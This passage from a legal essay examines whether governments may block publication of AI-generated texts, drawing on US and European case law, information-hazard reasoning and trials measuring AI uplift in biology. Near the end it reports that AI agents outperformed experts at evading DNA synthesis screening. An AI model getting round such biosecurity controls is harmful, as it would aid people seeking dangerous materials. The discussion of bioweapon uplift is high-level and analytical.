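| Brennan | Proof that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a troopship at sea |
| Stewart, White | Proof that disclosure "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people |
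| Marshall | Authority from Congress, which had refused to give it |
| Burger, Harlan, Blackmun (dissenting) | They would have kept restraints in place while the lower courts examined the case properly |

Stewart's standard has four parts. The damage must be direct, which rules out harm that depends on a long chain of other people's decisions, and immediate, which rules out harm that officials would have time to prevent by other means. It must also be irreparable and certain. Stewart did not spell out the terms this way, but his vote shows how strict he meant them to be. He voted for the newspapers even though he was convinced that the government was right about some of the documents, and so did White, who was confident that publication would do substantial damage.

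Only White joined Stewart's opinion, but *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats Stewart's sentence as the Court's own test, as many lawyers do. The sentence is still a good guide, because Stewart and White held the deciding votes. If the evidence had satisfied them, they and the three dissenters would probably have formed a majority, although White also had reservations because Congress had not authorised injunctions of this kind.

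Marshall relied mainly on that reservation. In 1917 Congress had rejected a proposal to let the president prohibit the publication of defence information in wartime, and in 1957 it rejected a proposal to make it generally a crime to disclose classified information. Marshall thought the courts should not give the president a power that Congress had withheld. If Congress passed a suitable statute, his argument would no longer apply, but Black's and Brennan's still would.

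Brennan objected above all to the quality of the proof. The government had said that publication "could", "might" or "may" damage the national interest, and he believed no court should restrain the press on the basis of conjecture. He applied this even to temporary orders, so he thought the judges who had stopped the newspapers for a few days to read the documents had also violated the First Amendment.

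The trial judge in New York had reasoned differently. In *United States v. New York Times Company* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 1971), he granted a restraining order until that Saturday. He expressed no view on who was right, but thought a brief delay would hurt the newspaper much less than publication would hurt the government if the government eventually won. This applies the argument from irreversible harm to a delay of a few days. But a government can make the same comparison in every case about secrets, so courts would grant temporary orders almost automatically once the government made the accusation.

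The dissenters' complaint about haste deserves some weight. Harlan pointed out that the briefs had reached the Court less than two hours before the hearing. Burger added that the *Times* had studied the documents for three or four months before it decided that a short delay was intolerable. But a newspaper that takes three months to check its story is exercising editorial judgment, which a court order against publication takes away. Harlan's own solution also left judges little to do. They would have confirmed that the subject fell within the president's foreign-affairs power and that the secretary of state or defence had personally considered the danger, but they would not have assessed the danger themselves.

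Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case as solicitor general, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication of the Pentagon Papers. That counts in favour of the Supreme Court majority, though Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the study, had kept back the volumes on peace negotiations.

The newspapers' victory did not guarantee them immunity from prosecution. White wrote that he could uphold criminal convictions on facts that would not justify an injunction, and he listed statutes that might apply, including one against publishing classified information about codes. Mark and Scher note that in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups without proof that any attack was imminent. They see the decision as encouraging for regulators who worry about speculative harms.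 But *Holder* concerned a criminal statute, so it is a better guide to what Congress may punish than to when a judge may block publication. The main precedent for blocking publication under Stewart's standard is *United States v. Progressive*, a 1979 trial-court decision about an article on the hydrogen bomb.

### Freedman v. Maryland

Under a licensing system, a publisher needs the government's approval before publishing, whereas in the Pentagon Papers case the government had to ask a court to stop publication. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film except newsreels to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* in Baltimore without submitting it, and the state prosecuted him, although it conceded that the board would have approved the film.

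The board had no deadline for its decisions. If it rejected a film, the exhibitor had to sue to show it, and the film stayed off the screen in the meantime. In the one case with a known timetable, the first court ruling took four months and the appeal took six. Few exhibitors would fight that long for a single film, so in practice the board's decisions were final.

The Supreme Court overturned Freedman's conviction. It did not forbid the advance screening of films altogether, but required three safeguards:

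- The censor must prove that the film is not protected speech. The exhibitor does not have to prove that it is.
- The censor must license the film or go to court within a short, specified time, and any restraint before a judge rules must be as brief as possible and only preserve the existing position.
- A court must give a final decision promptly.

Brennan offered a New York procedure for obscene books as a model. It provided for a hearing one day after the two sides had stated their positions and a decision within two days of the hearing. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Chicago's process was too slow because it allowed 50 to 57 days before the city had to go to court. Maryland meanwhile rewrote its law to put the burden on the board and provide quick court review. A dissenting U.S. Supreme Court justice later objected that even this version left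 exhibitors with the cost and delay of a challenge.

*Freedman* would not make a similar board for AI-generated text lawful, even if the board had a three-day deadline and a judge on call. The *Freedman* procedure was for separating obscene films, which the First Amendment does not protect, from films it does protect. In 1971 Brennan wrote that *Freedman* was "not in point" for the Pentagon Papers, because everyone agreed that the newspapers' material was protected. A board could at most screen AI-generated text for unprotected categories such as obscenity, and acting quickly would not allow it to suppress a protected report.

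Mark and Scher argue that *Freedman*-style safeguards could support a licensing system for AI models. They may be right about models, whose legal status is less settled, but their argument doesn't apply well to individual texts. People also generate far more text with AI in a day than any board could read. Because *Freedman* requires the government to act promptly, a board with a backlog would have to release the texts or sue over each one.

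### When a request becomes coercion

An official who cannot get an injunction may try informal pressure instead. The leading case on this is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission "to encourage morality in youth", which sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable for readers under 18. The commission had no power to ban anything, but in its letters it thanked the distributor for his cooperation, reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions, and mentioned that the police had the lists too.

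One wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, had received at least 35 of these notices. After each one, it stopped filling orders, collected unsold copies from shops and returned them to the publishers. A police officer usually visited to ask what it had done in response. The lists included the bestseller *Peyton Place*, and the state conceded that some of the listed titles were not legally obscene.

Rhode Island argued that the commission only gave advice, which Silverstein could ignore. Justice Brennan replied that people do not lightly disregard "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution from public officers. The Court treated the notices as a system of prior restraint with none of the usual safeguards, because the distributor had no hearing beforehand and no court reviewed the list.

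Brennan also noticed that distributors were likely to give in, because one that loses a few titles has little reason to sue. The Court therefore let the publishers sue instead. AI developers are in a similar position to distributors like Silverstein. A company whose models produce millions of answers a day loses almost nothing by suppressing one of them, and may lose a good deal by annoying a regulator.

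*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) also concerned pressure applied through a third party. The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York, told executives at Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing their unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described unlawful coercion. Vullo could criticise the NRA and enforce insurance law, but she could not use her enforcement powers to punish the NRA's advocacy through the companies it did business with. The case was still at an early stage, so the Court did not decide whether she had done so.

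*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided the same year, shows how hard it can be to get a court to rule on such a complaint. Two states and five social-media users sued federal officials who had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court ruled, six to three, that the plaintiffs lacked standing, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The platforms had their own policies on misinformation, some older than the officials' messages, and the plaintiffs could not show that the officials were responsible for particular removals or were likely to cause more. The Court therefore did not decide whether the officials had coerced the platforms.

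A 2025 letter to OpenAI illustrates both cases. Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, threatened to investigate the company after ChatGPT ranked Donald Trump worst among recent presidents on antisemitism. He called the answer objectively wrong and a possible misrepresentation to consumers.

FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* describes this as pressure to rewrite protected political speech. The complaint looks strong under *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* because Bailey had investigative powers and said he might use them. But FIRE cites no lawsuit and no change in ChatGPT's answers. A user who claimed to have lost access to an answer would face the same difficulty that defeated the plaintiffs in *Murthy*. FIRE points out that Bailey had represented Missouri in that case, opposing federal pressure on platforms.

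### The international standard

Neither of the main human-rights treaties that apply in Europe contains a presumption against prior restraint like the one in US law. Under Article 19(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, every restriction, before or after publication, must be set out in law, serve a listed aim and be necessary. The American Convention on Human Rights forbids almost all prior censorship, but the United States has never ratified it.

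Under the UN Human Rights Committee's general comment No. 34, a state that claims a restriction is necessary must show "in specific and individualized fashion the precise nature of the threat", so it can't rely on the claim that a kind of text is generally dangerous. The Committee also says that restrictions on websites should target specific content and not close whole sites. When the United States joined the Covenant, it declared that people cannot enforce these rights directly in American courts.

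Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights similarly requires any restriction to have a basis in law and be "necessary in a democratic society" for one of its listed aims, which include national security, public safety and preventing the disclosure of confidential information. The European Court of Human Rights gives national authorities some discretion in judging necessity, but the UN Committee refuses to.

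The European Court explained how this applies to injunctions in *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991). In 1986 the two newspapers had reported allegations from *Spycatcher*, the unpublished memoirs of Peter Wright, a former officer of the British security service MI5. English courts barred them from printing more of this material until a trial. In July 1987 the book went on sale in the United States, and people began bringing copies into Britain. The House of Lords nevertheless kept the injunctions in force, and they lasted until October 1988.

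The European Court held that Article 10 does not prohibit prior restraints as such, but that they are dangerous enough to require the most careful scrutiny. It noted that news is "a perishable commodity", which may lose all its value after even a short delay. The Court accepted the injunctions up to 30 July 1987, by fourteen votes to ten, because publication would have made the trial pointless. It held unanimously that they violated Article 10 after that date, because the book was no longer secret. The government still wanted to protect the service's reputation and discourage other officers from writing memoirs, but the Court did not think that this justified keeping readers from a book that was on sale abroad.

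Brennan would therefore have refused even a brief order of the kind that the European Court accepted for over a year. Ten of the Court's judges disagreed with its decision, so the point was close even there.

### An AI-written report in an American court

Suppose a researcher asks an AI system to examine the software of every water utility in her state, and it writes a 600-page report. She reads the summary and a few chapters, and plans to post the whole report on Friday. Thirty of the pages contain commands that might let an outsider stop the pumps. On the Tuesday before, a federal agency asks a court to block publication.

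1. The agency must identify its legal authority. White and Marshall would look for a statute that allows this kind of injunction. AI authorship makes no difference here unless Congress has legislated about it.

2. It must deal with the researcher's rights. She is a human publisher, but the agency might argue that the chapters she never opened are nobody's speech. This is the step at which AI authorship could matter most, since a court that agreed might apply a weaker test. She could weaken the argument by reading those chapters before Friday.

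3. To get a temporary order, it must give the judge evidence about particular pages. Brennan would demand full proof even now. Many judges would probably follow the New York trial judge and allow a few days. The report's length is a poor excuse for more, because the agency objects to thirty pages and the judge can read those in an afternoon.

4. It must prove that the harm is sure, direct, immediate and irreparable. Engineers would have to show that the commands work, that the utilities can't repair the software in time, and that an attack would cause lasting damage. AI authorship may actually make this harder for the agency. Nobody has tested the commands, and if the system invented them, they threaten no one. Mark and Scher, who favour restrictions, concede that no clear precedent supports a prior restraint based on speculative risk.

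5. It must show that an order would achieve something. White doubted that an injunction could help once many people had the Pentagon Papers. Here the agency would have to deal with the possibility that another user could ask the same system the same question and get similar commands.

6. It must ask for no more than it needs. At most that is an order covering the thirty pages until the utilities have repaired their software, with a prompt final ruling.

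If the agency fails, the government might still prosecute her under a suitable criminal statute after she posts the report. But many such statutes punish only people who know what they are disclosing, and because an AI wrote the report, she could truthfully say that she had not read the commands. The threat of punishment therefore does less to prevent harm from an AI-written text that its publisher hasn't read. This gives some support to the view that American law relies too heavily on punishment after publication. The agency can largely solve this problem by telling her what is on the thirty pages.

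### The same report under human-rights law

In a country bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, the agency would first need a law clear enough for the researcher to have foreseen the restriction. Public safety would count as a legitimate aim. The agency would then have to show that the restriction was necessary, with relevant and sufficient reasons for stopping these pages for this long. An order against all 600 pages would almost certainly fail.

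The agency would have a better chance of a temporary order than in the United States, because it could argue, as the British government did over *Spycatcher*, that a trial is pointless once the commands are public. National law may require more. In the United Kingdom, the Human Rights Act 1998 forbids an injunction before trial unless the applicant is likely to win. In *Cream Holdings v. Banerjee* (2004), the House of Lords held that a lower probability of winning can be enough if disclosure would have especially grave consequences. This resembles the expected-loss reasoning that Stewart's standard excludes.

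This analysis would change little if an AI had written the report. Article 10 protects the researcher's freedom to impart information and does not require her to have written it herself. The UN Committee requires an individual assessment, so the agency also could not argue that AI-written security reports are dangerous as a class.

If someone abroad posted the same thirty pages, *Observer and Guardian* would give the researcher a strong argument for lifting the order. Her argument would be weaker if the pages had not been published but another user could obtain them from the same AI system, because the book in *Observer and Guardian* was already on sale in 1987. The court would want to know how easily an ordinary user could get working commands from the system, which the agency could test.

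If the engineers thought there was a one-in-five chance that the commands worked, an American judge who followed Stewart would have to let the researcher post them on Friday, but a British judge could order her to wait while someone checked whether they worked.

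## Restricting text because its content is dangerous

Suppose engineers test the commands in the water utilities report and find that they work. The case for stopping publication is then stronger, but it is still incomplete because the same commands might be in a manual that anyone can buy, or the utilities might need to read them to repair their software. People who call a text too dangerous to publish often prove one of these points, such as that the instructions work, and assume the others.

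### What the claim involves

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined information hazards as risks that come from spreading true information. His aim was to list the kinds of harm, and he explicitly did not weigh them against the benefits of information. So a text can be an information hazard and still be worth publishing, such as a textbook on poisons that doctors use.

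An AI-written recipe for a weapon that would never work does not meet this definition, although it might injure someone who tried it. An expert who confirms that a recipe works makes it more useful to an attacker.

Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, such as a blueprint, from idea hazards, where a well-prepared reader needs only the general idea. He adds attention hazards, which arise when someone points to a dangerous possibility that is already public. An AI-written survey of published papers may pose an attention hazard even without new facts, because it picks out the few papers that matter. Stanford microbiologist David Relman tested a chatbot that volunteered steps in a hypothetical attack. He told the New York Times, "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026).

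Someone who wants to withhold a text because of its content should be able to say something about each of these:

1. Severity. How many people could the text help someone to hurt, and could anyone undo the damage?
2. Probability of misuse. Does anyone who might read the text want to do harm with it, and have the means? David Manheim, a researcher whom Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* interviewed, thinks people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. His answer is that most people don't want to commit it, and those who do rarely have the expertise.
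3. Uplift. How much does the text add to what the reader could already find? Google, OpenAI and Anthropic say that their chatbots' answers on pathogens reflect public information. Jasper Götting of the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio told Transformer that there is still a stark difference between getting everything in one answer and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself".
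4. Value to defenders and science. Who would use the text to prevent harm, or to learn something? Brian Hie, another Stanford researcher, used an AI system to design a virus that attacks harmful bacteria, and says that newer versions could help to fight cancer but might also design toxins.
5. Effectiveness. Would withholding the text actually keep the information from the people who would misuse it?

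The history of the atomic bomb contains evidence on both sides of the last question. In April 1940 American physicists agreed among themselves not to publish papers that might help Germany. A government history that Mark and Scher quote credits their silence with keeping from Germany a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had measured it wrongly, turned to heavy water instead, and never obtained enough. But the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) reports that a young Soviet physicist, G. N. Flyorov, looked through the foreign journals in 1942 and noticed that the leading names in nuclear research had disappeared. He inferred that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one.

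The five parts fit together in a rough calculation. Let L be the number of deaths in an attack, p₀ the chance of such an attack if the text stays private, and p₁ the chance if someone publishes it. Let k be the share of the added risk that withholding would really remove, and V the number of lives that publication would save. Withholding saves more lives than publication if

k × (p₁ − p₀) × L > V

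Suppose an attack would kill 100,000 people, and publishing a text would raise the chance of that attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1.4 in 10,000. Publication would add 4 expected deaths. If withholding the text would remove only a quarter of the added risk, because most attackers could get the same help elsewhere, it would save 1 life on average. Publication would then be better if it helped doctors save two.

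Nobody knows these numbers with any precision for a real text, so the calculation is mainly useful for seeing what an argument leaves out. An official who describes only the 100,000 deaths has estimated only L, and a company that says "this is all public" has addressed only the difference between p₁ and p₀.

### The hydrogen-bomb article

A federal judge in the Western District of Wisconsin had to assess most of these points in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, about how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that secrecy did not make the country safe. On 27 February 1979 the managing editor sent the Department of Energy a copy and asked it to check the technical details. The department replied that a significant part was secret and offered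 to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material, or on the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. It forbids anyone to disclose such data with reason to believe they will be used to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, and it lets the government seek an injunction.

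Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but restricted data are secret from the moment they exist, because they are defined only by their subject. Officials called such data "born classified". According to the House committee, the government told the court that even the parts of the article that were Morland's original work would be born classified. The government did not claim that he had seen classified documents.

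The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the information in public sources. The government replied that nobody had published the core of the article before, and that even public facts could become secret when combined. The physicist Hans Bethe supported the government in a sworn statement.

Judge Robert Warren agreed with the government. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive lines of research. He recalled that in the late 1930s a French team had overlooked a step in the nuclear chain reaction that now seems elementary, and no physicist noticed for about a year. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb in 1979, about 26 years after the first American explosion.

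Warren saw no reason why the public needed the article's technical details to debate nuclear policy. He relied most on what he called the disparity of risk: a later court could correct a mistaken injunction, but mistakenly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war. He offered the two sides a panel of five mediators, including two weapons scientists and two people from the media. The two sides did not agree to it in time, and he issued the injunction on 26 March.

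Warren was right that the harm would have been extreme, and he examined uplift with some care, but his reasoning on probability is much weaker. He found that the article "could" help a country move faster and then concluded that publication would do direct and immediate damage. A country that needs a large industry and years of work to use a text is not an immediate threat in the way that a submarine waiting for a troopship is. His argument from the disparity of risk is also too broad, because a judge who compares only the worst outcomes will stop any text with a conceivable link to nuclear war.

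Warren also distinguished the Pentagon Papers case by saying that the government had shown little there beyond possible embarrassment. That is hard to reconcile with the opinions of Stewart and White, who both expected some of the documents to do real damage and still voted for the newspapers. His better distinction was that Congress had passed a statute covering this material, whereas no statute had covered the Pentagon Papers in 1971.

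While the injunction was in force, other people worked out much of the information it was meant to withhold. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison printed a long letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had been studying the bomb as a hobby. The government abandoned the case, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November (Parker, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, 2009). The magazine had spent about $250,000 on lawyers.

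The injunction delayed the article for about seven months. The Department of Energy nevertheless told the House committee in 1980 that the Act had been an effective legal mechanism, because judges had enforced it. Congressman Paul McCloskey answered at a hearing that the Act had not suppressed the information. No appeals court reviewed Warren's reasoning, so the ruling is a weak precedent, although Parker notes that later judges can still draw on it.

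### Could the rule reach what a model derives from public sources?

Suppose a researcher uses an AI system to do roughly what Morland did without AI. The system reads everything that physicists have published on some question about nuclear weapons and infers a fact that the government keeps secret, and she plans to post the answer.

The Act seems to cover her text, because it applies to "all data" and has no exception for data that someone derives from public sources. Under the government's 1979 theory, the answer became restricted data as soon as the system wrote it. Warren gave that theory some support. He thought a court should give weight to the skill that Morland had needed to recognise the relevant facts and make the right guesses, and mentioned G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. But the House committee points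 out that Warren never expressly ruled on whether data can be born classified.

In the older case of *United States v. Heine* (1945), by contrast, a man had compiled reports for Germany on the American aircraft industry from magazines, catalogues and conversations at the World's Fair. A federal appeals court overturned his espionage conviction because his sources were lawfully open to anyone willing to collect the material. The case concerned a different statute, but the court rejected the idea that collecting public facts makes them secret. The committee concluded that courts decide such disputes case by case, and that public knowledge of the parts of a secret need not count as knowledge of the whole.

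Lawyers have also disagreed about whether the Act applies to publication. It punishes people who "communicate" restricted data, which Warren took to include printing the data in a magazine. An article in the New York Law Journal argued that national-security statutes typically distinguish communicating from publishing, and that the government had failed to equate the two in the Pentagon Papers case. A study in the *Columbia Law Review*, which the House committee cites, took similar words in the Espionage Act to cover publication, partly because a ban that left it out would hardly be workable.

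AI authorship matters most for the requirement of "reason to believe" that the data will injure the country. A researcher who doesn't understand what the system has inferred may have no such reason. Officials can easily give her one by telephoning her, as they telephoned the magazine, but then she and anyone she tells about the call will learn that the inference is probably right. In a 1975 case about the CIA, a federal appeals court observed that readers treat reports from uncertain sources as uncertain, but are likely to believe an official in a position to know. Official confirmation makes even more difference for AI-generated text, because readers would otherwise have good reason to suspect that the system had made it up.

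Little legal writing addresses this exact question, though Mark and Scher come closest. They cite the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, including research done outside government. But they expect courts to treat such a scheme as a classic prior restraint, subject to Stewart's standard. Their proposal concerns papers about how to build AI systems, so it supports a rule about AI-written weapons research only by analogy.

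The Act's wording probably covers the researcher's text, but a court would probably refuse to enforce it unless the government proved a danger at least as serious as the one Warren accepted. Enforcement would also be harder than it was against Morland, since other users might get the same inference from the same model. Even in his case, Floyd Abrams, a lawyer for the press, told the House committee that material cannot be "rebottled as a secret" once it is public.

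The Act covers only nuclear information, so it wouldn't apply to a text about pathogens or computer attacks. The Federation of American Scientists anticipated this gap in a brief that Warren quoted with approval. It suggested that genetic engineering might one day produce means of destruction whose details nobody ought to publish.

### Text that informs and text that functions

Much dangerous AI-generated text is computer code, and some judges give code less free speech protection because it directs a computer as well as expressing ideas. A programmer writes source code, which other programmers can read. A computer translates it into object code, the string of ones and zeros that it runs. Four cases from around 2000 deal with how free speech protection applies to code.

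Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. American export rules treated encryption software as a munition, so he needed a licence to publish it online. In 1996 a trial judge held that source code was speech. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999 and struck down the licensing rules as a prior restraint. The panel's decision concerned source code, and Mark and Scher read it as denying that object code is speech. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

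Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case. A draft order in *Junger v. Christopher* would have stopped officials from requiring him and his students to get a licence before disclosing their material. The trial judge ruled against him because he thought encryption code was mainly a functional device. In 2000 another federal appeals court disagreed and held that source code is protected, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. It added that judges could still consider the code's function when deciding how far the government may regulate it.

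*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows how much that qualification can matter. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted a program that removed copy protection from DVDs. A federal appeals court in New York accepted that the program was speech but held that the law was aimed at what the program did when someone ran it. The court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld an order that barred Corley from posting the program or knowingly linking to it. He could still write about how the copy protection worked.

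The same court had gone further a year earlier in *CFTC v. Vartuli*. A company sold software that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, and advertised that they should obey it without second-guessing. The court held that these signals, as the company sold them, were not protected speech because they were meant to make customers trade without thinking.

Suppose the thirty disputed pages on the water utilities contain a script that stops the pumps and an explanation of the weakness it exploits. After *Corley*, a government could argue that an order against the script should face only intermediate scrutiny, while an order against the explanation would have to meet the much stricter test for restrictions based on content. This distinction seems sensible if running the script takes no skill, but it is less convincing if any competent programmer could turn the explanation into a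 script in ten minutes, or ask an AI system to do it.

The distinction is also a poor guide to how much harm a text can do. The program in *Corley* let people copy films. Written instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen could help to kill thousands, but they look much more like ordinary speech because a person has to read, understand and carry them out. If an automated laboratory could carry out the same instructions directly, they would begin to resemble a program. Plain English can already work this way when an AI agent reads it and acts on it. A court would then have to decide whether a text "functions" because of how it is written or because of which machines are available.

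### Instructions for crime

A text can also be dangerous because it urges people to commit crimes or tells them how. The leading case on urging crime is *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Ohio had convicted a Ku Klux Klan leader for a rally speech in which he talked of possible "revengeance" against the government. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction, holding that a state may forbid advocacy of lawbreaking only if it is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it.

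Dangerous instructions usually can't be restricted under *Brandenburg*, which covers only advocacy of imminent lawless action, because a reader may use them years later and the author may not have advocated anything. A chemistry text, for example, can help someone kill without encouraging it. This is one reason Salib worries about treating AI output as fully protected speech. He thinks effective safety rules would have to stop dangerous outputs well before harm was imminent, and he doubts that many such rules would survive *Brandenburg* or strict scrutiny.

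*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) suggests that *Brandenburg* isn't the only test. Paladin had published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. In 1993 a man who had bought the book followed many of its instructions when he murdered two people in Maryland and a nurse who was caring for one of them. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding the murders. For the purposes of its defence, Paladin conceded that it had intended the book to help criminals, but argued that the First Amendment still protected it. A federal appeals court disagreed, holding that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy but not detailed instructions published to help someone commit a crime. The parties settled before trial.

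Paladin's concession makes the case unusual, since few publishers would repeat it. But the court said a jury could have inferred the same intent from the book itself. It also said that a publisher doesn't lose protection merely because it could foresee someone misusing its work. Otherwise a newspaper could be liable for an accurate account of how thieves robbed a bank.

Congress wrote a similar requirement into a 1999 statute, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), on information about explosives and weapons of mass destruction. It creates two offences:

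- teaching people to make or use such a weapon, or distributing information on how to do so, with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence;
- giving the information to a particular person while knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime.

The statute doesn't specify who must have written the information, so a person who posts AI-written bomb instructions hoping for an attack is as guilty as one who wrote them himself. It doesn't cover a scientist who posts an AI-written paper on pathogens to help other laboratories prepare, even if she badly misjudges the danger.

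Requiring intent is a sensible limit on a criminal law, which should punish people for what they meant to do. But intent is a poor measure of how dangerous a text is. People who publish text written by AI developers' models will seldom want to help murderers, so laws like 842(p) will rarely cover the more likely mistake, which is careless or over-optimistic publication. A government that wanted to stop such a text would need an injunction, and would have to prove that the text is dangerous.

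### What the evidence on uplift shows

To prove that a text is dangerous, a government would need evidence that it adds to what people can already do. The best experiment so far concerns biology. By early 2025 AI systems were outperforming specialists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Nobody knew whether such a model could help a beginner do the same work in a laboratory.

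In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, so a refusal to answer should rarely explain a failure. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups attempted five tasks that together represented the procedure for making a virus. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Participants received only safety instruction and a short course on using AI, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used the models.

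| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Same task, among people who attended regularly | 79.7% | 62.5% |
| Core-sequence rates assumed in planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |

The models made no significant difference to the main outcome, but very few people in either group succeeded, which made an effect hard to detect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Both they and outside forecasters had expected far more people to succeed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The forecasts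 that Hong and colleagues report averaged a 27% success rate with the models and 12% without.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI assistance made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The assistance could therefore have been a modest hindrance or a good deal of help, though they estimated the probability of some help at about 86%. For completing the whole sequence of three core tasks, the same model gave a ratio of only 1.32, also with a wide interval, so multiplying 1.4 by itself for each task would wrongly suggest that AI assistance nearly tripled the chance of finishing.

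People with the models did get further, with more of them reaching 21 of the 22 steps the study tracked. They still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and those who used the models most did no better at cell culture.

Results are very different for tasks done at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners eight sets of biosecurity questions. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two studies and concludes that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for physical work.

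The gap has two plausible explanations. One is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and practising and which no text conveys well. The other is that the models gave bad advice. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, an author of the trial, as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". According to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, a later analysis of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Better models could remove the barrier of bad advice without reducing the need for tacit knowledge.

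The trial tested models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best available. Hong and colleagues warn against using its results as a worst-case estimate. A trial of newer models could find much more uplift, but no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models has appeared.

It also tested conversations with a model rather than a published text. A text might help a beginner less, because the beginner can't show it a photograph of a failed experiment or ask it a follow-up question. But Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than beginners who used them, because the beginners did not get the models' best answers. If an expert got the best answer, corrected its mistakes and published it, a beginner might learn more from that page than from eight weeks with a chatbot. Checking, which usually makes a text more suitable for publication, could therefore make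 this one more dangerous.

In the earlier calculation, a ratio of 1.4 meant that withholding the text saved 1 life. At 2.62, the top of the trial's interval, withholding it would save about 4 lives. At 0.74, withholding it would lead to slightly less than one additional death, because the text would mislead attackers. These are not estimates for any real text, since success in a laboratory task is only a small part of an attack. But they show that a ratio near 1.4 can't justify suppressing a text without good estimates of everything else, and that if the possible attack is large enough, such a ratio doesn't show the text is safe either.

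A court would also ask whether another measure could prevent the harm. Anyone who wants to make a pathogen needs materials as well as instructions. The United States has introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which do not restrict what people may read or publish. According to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, RAND argues for several layers of protection, including screening materials and detecting misuse, because no single layer is enough. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports, for example, that AI agents outperformed the median human expert on a test of evading screening. A government that had never tried to control the materials would struggle to persuade a judge that it must suppress the text. It would have a better argument if it had tried and could show that this particular text helps people evade the controls.

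## What emergency precedents allow

In an emergency, governments tend to restrict whole kinds of text without proving that any particular text is dangerous, sometimes on suspicion alone. They expect the public to tolerate this because the emergency will end. The largest American programme of this kind was the Office of Censorship, which operated from December 1941 to November 1945.

### The Office of Censorship

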